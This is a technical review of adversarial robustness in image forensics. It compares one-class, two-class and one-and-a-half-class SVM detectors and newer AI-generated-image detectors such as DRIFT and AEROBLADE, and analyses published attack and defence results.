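Real images violate several of these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and SPAM features measure how they depend on each other. An attacker who perfectly corrects the histogram may therefore leave traces that the defender in the game cannot use. The analyst also does not know P_X. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, analysed a version in which both players know the authentic source only from samples. They found that this favours the attacker, although the security margin is the same as in the original game. They also found that in long sequences it makes no difference whether the attacker has the defender's own training sample or an independent one, which is a reason not to rely on a secret training set.

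*Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) strengthens the attacker by letting them add fake samples to the training data or replace some of the real ones. The corrupted data can also cause false alarms by affecting the detector's decisions on authentic images.

The theory also seems to conflict with the earlier resizing results, where leaving out the enlarged images made the detector less accurate. But the game involves very long sequences and only measures how fast errors shrink, while a real detector has to learn hundreds of features from a limited number of images. So the game supports using a tight region around authentic images, but it doesn't show that a one-class support vector machine finds the best one.

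### Learning from real photographs to recognise generated ones

Training on authentic images is attractive for detecting generated images because new generators keep appearing, and a detector trained on the output of one may miss images from the next. Most recent methods use the output of a large, general-purpose pretrained network as features. Niu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images*, found that CLIP places real photographs in a compact group, with most generated images outside it. They also found that CLIP alone could not reliably tell the two apart, and their detector learns from both kinds of image.

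Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained on real photographs only, from the MIT-5K, LSUN and RAISE collections. They began with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, which they left unchanged, and added two small networks that convert its output into two separate descriptions of an image. Training makes the "robust" description change little when the image undergoes mild blur, compression or a similar everyday process. The "fragile" description has to change more under harsher treatment, such as heavy compression or pixelation. To test an image, the detector applies both kinds of processing and computes

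S(x) = D_R(x) + 0.3 − D_F(x),

where D_R is the change in the robust description and D_F the change in the fragile one. In real photographs D_F should exceed D_R by at least 0.3, so a positive S means that the detector classifies the image as generated. The detector computes this score for separate patches and takes the median of the most suspicious ones, which also shows where in the image the problem lies.

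In one-class training, a network trained only to keep an image's description the same under processing can succeed by giving every image the same, useless description. Two-class training avoids this problem. Ameta and colleagues prevent it mainly by requiring a third network to rebuild the image from the two descriptions. Without that requirement, the AUC on images from the generator SDXL-Turbo fell from 0.98 to 0.81.

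The table compares DRIFT's accuracy with that of two detectors trained on both real and generated images.

| Test images | DRIFT | FatFormer | FerretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 94.3% | 99.5% | 92.6% |
| Deepfake | 91.2% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| Guided diffusion | 92.9% | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Openjourney | 97.4% | 58.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini | 93.2% | not given | 50.9% |
| ChatGPT | 94.8% | not given | 99.1% |

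DRIFT is rarely the most accurate detector, but its accuracy is at least 91% on every generator that Ameta and colleagues list, while each of the others does little better than chance on some generators. One would hope for this consistency from a detector trained without generated images. Some of the figures need care. The stated mean accuracy for the older generators is 97.8%, but the five listed average 95.2%, so the stated mean may include others that the table omits. Some of the real test photographs come from LSUN, one of the training collections. Ameta and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images, 95% accuracy could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 10%.

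DRIFT was not tested against adversarial images. Its rule gives some reason for concern, because it accepts any image whose fragile description changes enough, with no upper limit. An attacker may therefore only need to make a generated image's fragile description less stable, without making the image resemble a photograph. Training a detector only on authentic images doesn't guarantee that it will accept only images similar to them.

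*Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes single-class attribution modelling, which uses one class for only part of the training. An autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D learns to reconstruct the CLIP features of one kind of image, either real or generated. For a new image with features f, the method computes the reconstruction error of each feature, |f − D(E(f))|. A small classifier, trained on both real and generated images, then uses these errors to decide whether the image is real or generated.

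He and colleagues tested the method on images from 15 generators. When the autoencoder was trained on real photographs, the method averaged 91.7% or 93.0% accuracy, depending on the collection. When it was trained on the output of a single generator, the average ranged from 90.8% to 93.9%. FatFormer, the best-performing older detector, averaged 85.0% after training on the same ProGAN collection. The gains were uneven, and the new method reached only 70.5% on Midjourney images when trained on that collection.

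Since generated images worked as well as real ones, the improvement doesn't appear to depend on any special property of authentic images. It may come from the reconstruction errors, which separate the two classes more clearly than the original CLIP features do. The final classifier still draws a boundary between two classes, so it won't necessarily reject an image unlike either. He and colleagues found that their detector remained more accurate than the others under JPEG compression and blur, but they didn't test it against adversarial attacks.

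### Detectors that recognise what a generator can reproduce

Another group of detectors reverses the autoencoder test. Many image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models, which create an image in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. An image from this decoder tends to change little when it passes through the matching encoder and the same decoder, while a real photograph loses more detail. The detector AEROBLADE therefore passes an image through the generator's autoencoder and classifies it as generated if the reconstruction error is low. It needs no training beyond choosing a threshold.

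Four related detectors appear in the attack studies below:

- HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, so that smooth backgrounds matter less.
- RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, and can add a second score that measures how well the generator removes noise from the image's compressed form.
- DIRE runs the image through the whole diffusion process and back, and trains a classifier on the differences.
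- LaRE² replaces that slow process with a single step on the compressed image.

AEROBLADE draws a boundary around generated images and classifies everything outside it as real. A forger therefore only has to increase an image's reconstruction error enough to cross that boundary, and the result doesn't have to resemble a photograph. This is much easier than moving an image into a bounded region, as in the earlier example of the authentic image near the edge of a ball.

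Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, built two attacks on this principle. The first changes the image so that its compressed form is as far as possible from the original's. The second directly increases the difference between the image and its reconstruction. Neither attack uses the detector, only an autoencoder of the kind it relies on. A forger who uses an open-source generator already has the matching autoencoder.

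They altered 300 generated images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and left 100 real photographs unchanged. With changes limited to three or four grey levels per pixel, the AUC of AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD generally fell to 0.5 or below, though RDD was slightly more robust than the other two. The attacks also worked against detectors that used a different generator's autoencoder. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, restored a little of the lost performance, but stronger compression harmed detection more than the attack.

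The changes can still be visible despite the small pixel limits. At three grey levels, images from the second attack scored about 0.38 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.24 for the first. Demchenko and colleagues accept that the second attack is more effective but also more visible.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE with full knowledge of each detector. They prepared a version of each detector for each of four generators and tested each version on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. They changed the images by up to eight grey levels, trying to make real images look generated and generated images look real. Accuracy fell to nearly 0 in all 12 cases.

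When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind the target detector, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a complete loss of detection, but they also found that the attacked detectors tend to put every image in the same class, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. Whether forgeries get through therefore depends on the class. When they showed the detectors pure noise, AEROBLADE classified all of it as real, while the version of DIRE trained on the generator ADM classified all of it as generated. If attacked images have the same effect, forgeries would get past AEROBLADE but not past that version of DIRE, which would also flag every attacked authentic photograph as generated.

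The comparison with random noise shows that the attacks do more than degrade the image. DIRE was still about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75% on FLUX images with random noise of up to eight grey levels.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences. One, diffusion purification, adds some noise to an image and then uses a generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the adversarial change too. Accuracy on attacked images mostly stayed near 50%. Purification also removed the traces the detectors need, so accuracy on unattacked images fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE.

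The other defence was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. AEROBLADE has no classifier to train, so the table covers only the other two detectors.

| Images from | DIRE, unattacked | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unattacked | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
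| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

The result for LaRE² on FLUX images is an exception to the claim that standard defences fail, although one success in eight is weak evidence that they work. Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much an attack changes the reconstruction error. For DIRE, the change was about 90% as large as the original error, leaving hardly any of the signal intact. The change was smaller for LaRE². The training method may also have contributed. To save computation, they trained DIRE against small changes to its error maps but tested it against changes to the image itself, which can alter those maps much more.

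Demchenko and colleagues did not test a defence, but one of their side experiments suggests one. RDD's second score was almost useless on unattacked Midjourney images, because the generator handled these and real photographs equally well. The score became more accurate as the attack grew stronger, because the attack moved the images away from anything the generator could handle and so made them easier to tell from photographs. Adding this score made RDD clearly harder to fool with the attack on the compressed form, but helped much less against the attack on the reconstruction. The test used only 100 generated images, and neither attack was designed to keep the second score low.

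### What closing the region would change

The detectors in this section differ in what they do with an image unlike anything in their training data.

| Detector | Accepts an image as authentic if | Can it accept an image unlike any photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Its features are similar enough to those of authentic images | No, unless its features look authentic |
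| Autoencoder trained on authentic images | The reconstruction error is low | Yes, if the autoencoder happens to reproduce it |
| DRIFT | The fragile description changes sufficiently more than the robust one | Yes |
| Single-class attribution modelling | A two-class classifier decides for "real" | Yes |
| AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD's image score | The generator's autoencoder reproduces it badly | Yes |

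An attacker can defeat AEROBLADE by increasing a generated image's reconstruction error. Against an autoencoder trained on authentic images, this would make detection more likely, because that detector flags large errors. The attacker would have to reduce the error instead. Jiang and colleagues note a related asymmetry in AEROBLADE, where an attack can increase the error of a generated image without any fixed limit but cannot reduce the error of a real one below zero.

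The protection a one-class support vector machine gives depends on the features it uses. It accepts only images whose features fall in a closed region, but the forger is trying to limit distortion in the pixels. If a change of a few grey levels can move an image's features almost anywhere, the attacker can steer them into that region with little distortion. Large neural networks are known to be sensitive in this way, and the attacks by Eddoubi and colleagues on CLIP-based detectors suggest that CLIP's features are too. Features that respond only gradually to pixel changes would make a closed region more useful, but they might also miss the faint traces that distinguish a good forgery.

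A direct test would fit a one-class and a two-class support vector machine to the same DINOv2 features, attack both with full knowledge, and compare the distortion each attack requires. Neither Ameta and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran this test, so it is still unknown whether closing the region forces an attacker to distort modern generated images noticeably more.

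## Building the one-and-a-half-class classifier

A one-class detector keeps its acceptance region closed, but it loses accuracy because it never learns what manipulated images look like. In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) proposed a design that learns from both legitimate and malicious examples and still closes the region. A two-class detector and two one-class detectors each score the input. A final one-class detector, the combiner, learns what these three scores look like for legitimate inputs and rejects any input whose scores look different. Biggio and colleagues built the system to catch spam and malicious PDF files, and Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi adapted it to image forensics four years later.

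### Earlier ensembles and the first one-and-a-half-class tests

The idea of combining several one-class detectors comes from network security. An intrusion detector called PAYL learned how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and raised an alarm when a packet differed too much. Researchers then showed that an attacker could replace and add bytes until a malicious packet had normal byte frequencies. Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, responded by describing each packet in several ways. One description counts pairs of adjacent bytes, another counts pairs with one byte between them, and others use wider gaps. A separate one-class support vector machine learns normal traffic from each description, and a majority vote classifies the packet. An attacker has to imitate normal traffic in several descriptions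 at once, which Perdisci, Gu and Lee call "intuitively harder" than evading a single model.

Giacinto and Roli (2008), in *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers*, gave each group of similar network services its own model and threshold. Giacinto, Perdisci and Roli combined one-class detectors to label traffic as normal or as one of several classes of attack. The evidence that such ensembles resist attacks designed to blend in with normal traffic was mixed. Ariu and Giacinto (2009), in *McPAD*, tested their ensemble against such attacks and reported a relatively high detection rate only "in some cases".

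Biggio and colleagues added a two-class detector and let the system learn how to combine the scores. They reason that training a two-class detector minimises errors on the training examples, so how it labels regions without examples doesn't affect the training. Once the detector is in use, attackers change their malicious inputs while legitimate inputs stay the same, so all the additional errors are missed detections. Labelling nearly empty regions as malicious prevents many of these errors and causes few false alarms, because legitimate inputs rarely fall there. Unlike many earlier defences, this one doesn't require the designer to predict how the attacker will alter the input.

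Tests of the design used 5,000 emails, described by the presence or absence of 500 words, and 2,000 PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurs. The attacker could change a limited number of words in an email but could only add keywords to a PDF file, because removing them can corrupt the file. Since blocking a legitimate email does more harm than letting some spam through, the tests measured the average detection rate at false alarm rates below 1%.

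Without an attack, the combined classifier caught about as much spam as the two-class detector, while the one-class detectors did very badly. As the number of changed words grew, the two-class detector's performance dropped sharply and the combined classifier's declined more slowly. On PDF files, the one-class detectors overtook the two-class detector once the attacker could add enough keywords, but the combined classifier did clearly better than either. The pattern was the same whether the attacker had perfect knowledge or trained a surrogate on a fifth as much data.

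Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, then applied classifier diversity, an idea from machine learning, to image watermarks. A watermark detector decides whether a picture contains a hidden mark, so, like a two-class classifier, it divides pictures into two classes. An attacker who can query the detector may alter a marked picture step by step until the detector no longer finds the mark. Quiring et al. report that combining diverse classifiers can block such attacks.

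### Three detectors and a combiner

The forensic version by Barni and colleagues uses four support vector machines. Three receive the 686 SPAM features of an image, and the fourth, the combiner, receives only their scores.

| Detector | Learns from | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class | Authentic and manipulated images | Authentic |
| Authentic-only | Authentic images | Similar to authentic images |
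| Manipulated-only | Manipulated images | Similar to manipulated images |
| Combiner | The three scores of authentic images | Authentic |

Each first-stage detector j uses the support vector machine formula given earlier, with the sign of each weight written separately as a label yᵢ:

dⱼ(x) = Σ yᵢαⱼᵢ exp(−γⱼ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + bⱼ.

The weights αⱼᵢ are now all zero or more. For the two-class detector, the label is +1 for an authentic image and −1 for a manipulated one. For the one-class detectors it is always +1. (The paper gives the two-class labels as 0 and 1, but a label of 0 would remove half of the training images from the sum. The signs used here match the plotted scores.)

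The combiner applies the same kind of formula to the scores d(x) = (d₁(x), d₂(x), d₃(x)):

f(x) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ_f‖d(x) − d(xᵢ)‖²) + b_f.

The xᵢ in this sum are all authentic images, and the aᵢ are again weights of zero or more. The combined classifier accepts an image as authentic if f(x) is above 0, which requires the image's three scores to be close to those of authentic images. A difference of 1 counts the same in any of the three scores.

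As an invented example, suppose authentic images typically score 1.2, 0.1 and −0.4, and the combiner accepts any three scores within a distance of 0.8 from that point.

| Image | Two-class | Authentic-only | Manipulated-only | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera photograph | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Authentic |
| Enlarged image | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | Manipulated |
| Cartoon | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | Manipulated |
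| Enlarged image, pushed just across the two-class boundary | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Manipulated |

The two-class detector would accept the cartoon, but the combiner rejects it because both one-class detectors reject it. The combiner also rejects the attacked image, partly because its two-class score of 0.05, though high enough for the two-class detector to accept, is much lower than authentic images normally score.

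### Separate images for each stage

Barni and colleagues divided their 7,997 RAISE images into five sets and made a manipulated copy of every image.

| Camera images | Use |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | Training the three first-stage detectors |
| 1,000 | Choosing their settings |
| 700 | Training the combiner |
| 300 | Choosing its settings |
| 997 | Testing the combined classifier |

The combiner needs its own training images because a detector tends to score the images it learned from more confidently than new ones. A combiner trained on those scores might reject new photographs because their scores are less confident. A set of 700 images is enough because the combiner only has to learn the distribution of three numbers.

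To save time, they reduced every photograph to about 1072 × 770 pixels by dropping pixels. This avoids interpolation, which would have left resizing traces in the authentic images. But neighbouring pixels in the reduced images were not neighbours in the camera, so the statistics of full-size photographs may differ from those the detectors learned.

### Weighting the two errors

For each detector, a search over possible settings looked for the pair with the lowest weighted error,

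α × false alarm rate + β × missed detection rate.

The two-class detector used equal weights of 0.5. The one-class detectors in the first stage used α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, and the combiner used α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The attacker wants missed detections, so the unequal weights favour settings that avoid them.

Suppose one setting gives 2% false alarms and 8% missed detections, and another gives 12% and 4%. With equal weights, the weighted errors are 5% and 8%, so the search picks the first setting. With a weight of 0.2 on false alarms and 0.8 on missed detections, they are 6.8% and 5.6%, so it picks the second.

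These weights should give the authentic-only detector and the combiner a small acceptance region that is hard to enter, and the manipulated-only detector a large one that is hard to leave. Barni and colleagues expected the two-class detector to make up for the resulting loss of accuracy, and they report that the combined classifier stayed accurate on unattacked images even with very unequal weights.

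The search tested each setting on both authentic and manipulated images. So although the authentic-only detector learns only from authentic images, the size of its region depends partly on manipulated ones. An analyst facing an unknown manipulation could not tune the detector this way.

Nowroozi's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (2020), includes the same experiments and lists the chosen settings. C is the penalty for misclassifying a training image, and ν and γ have the same meanings as in the previous section.

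| Task | Two-class (C, γ) | Authentic-only (ν, γ) | Manipulated-only (ν, γ) | Combiner (ν, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 2¹¹, 2⁻¹ | 2⁻³, 2⁹ | 2⁻⁹, 2⁷ | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Median filtering | 2¹¹, 2⁻¹ | 2⁻⁵, 2⁷ | 2⁻⁹, 2⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Contrast enhancement | 2¹¹, 2⁻¹ | 2⁻³, 2⁹ | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁷ | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰ |

Since ν limits the share of training images outside the region, the table shows how strict each detector is. For resizing, the authentic-only detector may exclude up to 625 of its 5,000 training images, while the manipulated-only detector may exclude at most nine. This gives the authentic-only detector a small region and the manipulated-only detector a large one, as intended.

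The combiner's settings are harder to reconcile with the aim of a small region. With ν = 2⁻¹⁰, it may not exclude any of its 700 training images. Its γ is so low that, unless the scores differ by tens of units, its region is roughly the smallest ball that contains the scores of all 700. Both values are the lowest that the search allowed, so a wider search might have chosen lower ones. Barni and colleagues consider the result favourable because a detector that relies on few training images is less likely to overfit. But the search counted missed detections only among manipulated images that had not been attacked. If their scores were far from those of authentic images, even a large region would exclude them, and the heavy weight on missed detections would have had little effect.

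### Accuracy without an attack

Barni and colleagues trained a separate system for each of three manipulations: enlargement by a factor of 1.3, median filtering, and contrast enhancement. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of a 3 × 3 block. The contrast enhancement method, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, evens out brightness levels region by region and limits how strongly it amplifies noise. The table shows the AUC on unattacked images.

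| Task | Two-class | Authentic-only | Manipulated-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Median filtering | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contrast enhancement | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The combined classifier recovers most of the performance that the one-class detectors lose on resizing and contrast enhancement. They lose almost nothing on median filtering. The AUCs in the table cover all false alarm rates, whereas the spam figures covered only rates below 1%. In an extreme case, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 could miss every manipulated image at false alarm rates below 1%, so the table does not show how well the system would work where false alarms have to be very rare.

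For resizing, they also measured accuracy after JPEG compression and after adding random noise, neither of which occurred in training.

| Processing | Two-class | Authentic-only | Manipulated-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 98 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| JPEG quality 95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| JPEG quality 85 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
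| Noise, variance 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Noise, variance 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Noise, variance 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Noise, variance 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Under compression, the combined classifier's accuracy stays within two percentage points of the two-class detector's, although both one-class detectors are much less accurate. At the three weaker noise levels, it is more accurate than any of the detectors it combines, so its output is not just the two-class detector's. At the strongest level, the manipulated-only detector alone is more accurate. Both one-class detectors improve slightly as the noise increases, which Barni and colleagues don't explain.

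As with DRIFT, the accuracy figures don't show the false alarm rate. An accuracy of 0.88 at JPEG quality 85 could mean the system flags up to 24% of authentic photographs, and quality 85 is mild compression for a picture found online. The obvious remedy, which the paper leaves for later work, is to include compressed and noisy images in the training data.

### Attacking one member and attacking the whole

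Barni and colleagues tested security on 100 manipulated images for each task. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and measured how much distortion a successful attack needs. Biggio and colleagues had instead limited the number of changes and measured how many attacks the classifier still caught.

The attack changes pixels directly because there is no simple way to turn a desired set of SPAM features back into an image. It estimates how changing each pixel would affect the detector's score, then alters a share of the pixels in the direction that makes the image look more authentic. If altering the largest permitted share is not enough, the attack keeps those changes and starts another round. The attack used a safety margin of zero.

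Attacking the combined classifier requires the effect of each pixel on the final score. For a pixel p, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂p = (∂f/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂p) + (∂f/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂p) + (∂f/∂d₃)(∂d₃/∂p).

Each term multiplies the effect of the pixel on one detector's score by the effect of that score on the combiner. Someone who knows the whole system can therefore still work out the direction of attack despite the combiner.

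An attack that targeted only the two-class detector fooled it every time, in a single round, but never fooled the combined classifier, whose scores for the attacked images stayed far below the threshold. An attacker who knows only about the two-class detector and stops at its boundary would therefore fail against the combined classifier.

The zero safety margin makes this result look stronger than it is. A support vector machine that cleanly separates its training images gives the authentic ones a score of about 1 or more, but the attack stopped when its images scored just above 0. The combiner could have rejected those images on their two-class score alone. Li and colleagues found that wider margins greatly increased attack transfer between neural networks. A fairer test would have pushed the images further past the two-class boundary before running the combiner on them.

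The attack on the combined classifier succeeded on all 100 images in every task, usually after more than one round. The table compares the distortion the two attacks introduced. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the average mean squared error (MSE) using PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), and a higher value means less distortion.

| Measure | Resizing | Median filtering | Contrast enhancement |
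|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, attack on the two-class detector | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| MSE, attack on the combined classifier | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| PSNR, attack on the two-class detector | 58.1 dB | 54.7 dB | 53.8 dB |
| PSNR, attack on the combined classifier | 55.8 dB | 50.3 dB | 51.8 dB |
| Pixels changed, attack on the two-class detector | 9.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
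| Pixels changed, attack on the combined classifier | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.1% |

Barni and colleagues write that the error more than doubled for resizing and contrast enhancement and almost doubled for median filtering. Their figures show the opposite pattern, with only median filtering more than doubling. Nowroozi's thesis repeats both the figures and the mistaken description. The square root of the error, which measures the typical size of a change in grey levels, rose by a factor of 1.7 for median filtering and 1.3 for the other two.

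The attacker also made larger changes to individual pixels. For contrast enhancement, the share of changed pixels rose by less than a quarter, while the mean squared error rose by 59%.

The combined classifier makes the forger's task somewhat harder, but the attack is still almost certainly invisible to a viewer. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB, and the attacked images all have a higher PSNR than that on average.

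Nowroozi also reports the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. When the attack targeted the combined classifier, SSIM fell from 0.979 to 0.961 for resizing, from 0.975 to 0.958 for median filtering, and from 0.992 to 0.987 for contrast enhancement. These values are surprisingly low. With the usual constants for 8-bit images, a mean squared error of 0.17 cannot reduce the index below about 0.97, so the two measures probably use different pixel scales. The direction of the change agrees with the other results, but the SSIM values are not evidence that the attack is visible.

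The distortion ratios also depend on the attack. This attack follows the local slope of the score, so the distortion it produces is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. A better attack might succeed with less, particularly against the combined classifier, where this one usually needed several rounds. Some of the apparent gain in security may therefore arise because the attack is less efficient against the more complicated classifier.

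For comparison, Barni and colleagues attacked a convolutional neural network trained on the same three tasks. The network classifies patches of 128 × 128 pixels and adds up the results, so the attacker only had to change the classification of half the patches and could choose the easiest ones. The average mean squared error was 0.055 for resizing, 0.094 for median filtering and 0.347 for contrast enhancement. Fooling the network took less distortion than fooling the combined classifier on every task, but more than fooling the two-class support vector machine on contrast enhancement. These comparisons are approximate because the attack method was different. Barni and colleagues did not test neural networks as members of a one-and-a-half-class classifier.

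### A successful attack that most members still recognise

If the combiner accepts only scores like those of authentic images, an image that fools it should also look fairly authentic to the one-class detectors. Nowroozi's thesis gives the share of attacked images that each detector misclassified.

| Target of the attack | Task | Two-class | Authentic-only | Manipulated-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
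| Two-class detector | Resizing | 100% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Two-class detector | Median filtering | 100% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Two-class detector | Contrast enhancement | 100% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Combined classifier | Resizing | 100% | 1% | 9% | 100% |
| Combined classifier | Median filtering | 100% | 20% | 21% | 100% |
| Combined classifier | Contrast enhancement | 100% | 23% | 14% | 100% |

For resizing, the attack on the combined classifier fooled the authentic-only detector in 1% of cases and the manipulated-only detector in 9%. The attack on the two-class detector fooled them at almost the same rates but never fooled the combined classifier. The additional distortion from the attack on the combined classifier changed the combiner's decision on all 100 images but hardly any of the one-class detectors' decisions.

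Barni and colleagues take this as confirmation that closed regions are hard to enter, and say the attack succeeds mainly because the two-class detector fails "to a strong extent". That does not explain why the combiner, itself a one-class detector trained only on the scores of authentic images, was also fooled. At least 90 of the 100 enlarged images fooled it while both one-class detectors still classified them correctly, so a majority vote among the three members would have caught them.

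## Why the combined detector can be easier to fool, and how to repair it

However, a majority vote does not reliably repair the combined detector. Lorch and colleagues built the same kind of classifier in 2023 and attacked it with full knowledge of the system. Of the 100 attacked images that fooled the combiner, 77 also fooled both the two-class detector and the manipulated-only detector, so a majority vote would have accepted them too. At five of the six safety margins they tried, fooling the combined classifier took less distortion than fooling the two-class detector alone.

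They used the same task as in 2019, recognising images enlarged by a factor of 1.3. From each of 999 RAISE photographs they cut 25 greyscale patches of 512 × 512 pixels, skipping patches that were badly overexposed or mostly flat, and made an enlarged copy of every patch. They used patches from 799 photographs for training, those from another 100 for validation, and the rest for testing. The members and the combiner were again support vector machines, tuned with the same error weights as before.

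To compare detectors that score on different scales, Lorch and colleagues expressed safety margins as percentiles of authentic validation images' scores. At margin 0, an attacked image only has to cross the detector's normal boundary. At margin 25, it has to score higher than a quarter of the authentic images. An analyst who set the threshold there would reject 25% of authentic images. These rejections are false alarms, though the paper calls them missed detections.

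The table gives the average distortion needed to fool each detector, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. The last two columns show how many of the successful attacks on the combined classifier also fooled its one-class members. All of these attacks fooled the two-class member.

| Margin | Two-class detector alone | Combined classifier | Authentic-only member fooled | Manipulated-only member fooled |
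|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.224 | 19% | 77% |
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.236 | 29% | 94% |
| 25 | 0.304 | 0.268 | 36% | 94% |
| 50 | 0.322 | 0.285 | 49% | 100% |
| 75 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 55% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.355 | 0.329 | 62% | 100% |

At margin 0, fooling the combined classifier requires 16% more distortion than fooling the two-class detector, which agrees with the direction of the 2019 results. At margin 1 it requires 16% less, and it also requires less at every higher margin. This reversal also appears with the older attack from the 2019 experiments, so the new attack is not responsible for it. At margin 90, the older attack required a distortion of 0.496 for the two-class detector and 0.396 for the combined classifier.

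The two-class detector's figure rises steeply between margins 0 and 1 because its training leaves a wide gap between the scores of authentic and enlarged images. Its normal threshold lies inside this gap, so an attacker who wants to match even the lowest-scoring authentic images has to cross the rest of the gap. The combined classifier benefits little from the gap, and Lorch and colleagues trace this classifier's weakness to three faults in the combiner.

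### Scores on different scales

The combiner gives a difference of 1 the same weight in each of the three scores, which makes sense only if the scores have similar ranges. Training scales the scores of a two-class support vector machine so that the images nearest the boundary score about 1 or −1. The scores of a one-class support vector machine have no such fixed scale and may differ by only a few hundredths.

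The first row of the following invented example gives typical scores for an authentic image, and the distances in the other rows are measured from those scores. The distances in the last column use scores divided by their standard deviation among authentic images, which is 0.2 for the two-class detector and 0.01 for the other two.

| Image | Two-class | Authentic-only | Manipulated-only | Distance, unscaled | Distance, scaled |
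|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical authentic image | 1.2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Another authentic image | 1.0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Attacked image | 1.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4.2 |

Both one-class detectors clearly reject the attacked image. But without scaling, the attacked image lies closer to the typical authentic image than the second photograph does, so any combiner that accepts that photograph will probably accept the attacked image too.

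Lorch and colleagues observed this fault when they trained the system to detect a slight Gaussian blur. The one-class members had accuracies of 0.97 and 0.93, but their scores were almost a hundred times smaller than those of the two-class detector, so they had almost no effect on the combined output. Fooling the combined classifier then took about as much distortion as fooling the two-class detector alone.

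Ignoring the one-class scores can also reopen the acceptance region. The constant b determines the two-class score far from all the training images. If b falls within the range that the combiner accepts, the system will accept images unlike any it was trained on.

### A region that covers rejected scores

Even with equal scales, the combiner can accept scores that its member detectors would flag as manipulated. Suppose that authentic images score between 1 and 3 on the two-class detector and between −0.1 and 0.5 on the authentic-only detector. The smallest circle around all these scores is centred at (2, 0.2) with a radius of about 1.04. That circle also contains an attacked image with scores of 1.5 and −0.6, although no authentic image scores below −0.1 on the authentic-only detector.

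The tuning procedure doesn't reveal the problem because it tests only unattacked images. Ordinary enlarged images, with scores of perhaps −2 and −1, lie far outside the circle, so nothing in the search favours a tighter region.

Some of this leniency is deliberate, because the authentic-only detector rejects a few authentic images and the combined classifier regains accuracy by accepting them. An attacker can exploit this, since a manipulated image with convincing two-class scores can be accepted without fully passing the other detectors.

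Lorch and colleagues plotted a slice through the combiner's acceptance region for the resizing task. The region includes points where both the two-class and the authentic-only detectors reject the image. They write that all three detectors reject images there, but in the plot they fixed the manipulated-only detector's score at −1, which counts as authentic, so it shows only two rejections. Either way, the combiner accepts images that most of its members would reject.

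### Highest confidence at middling scores

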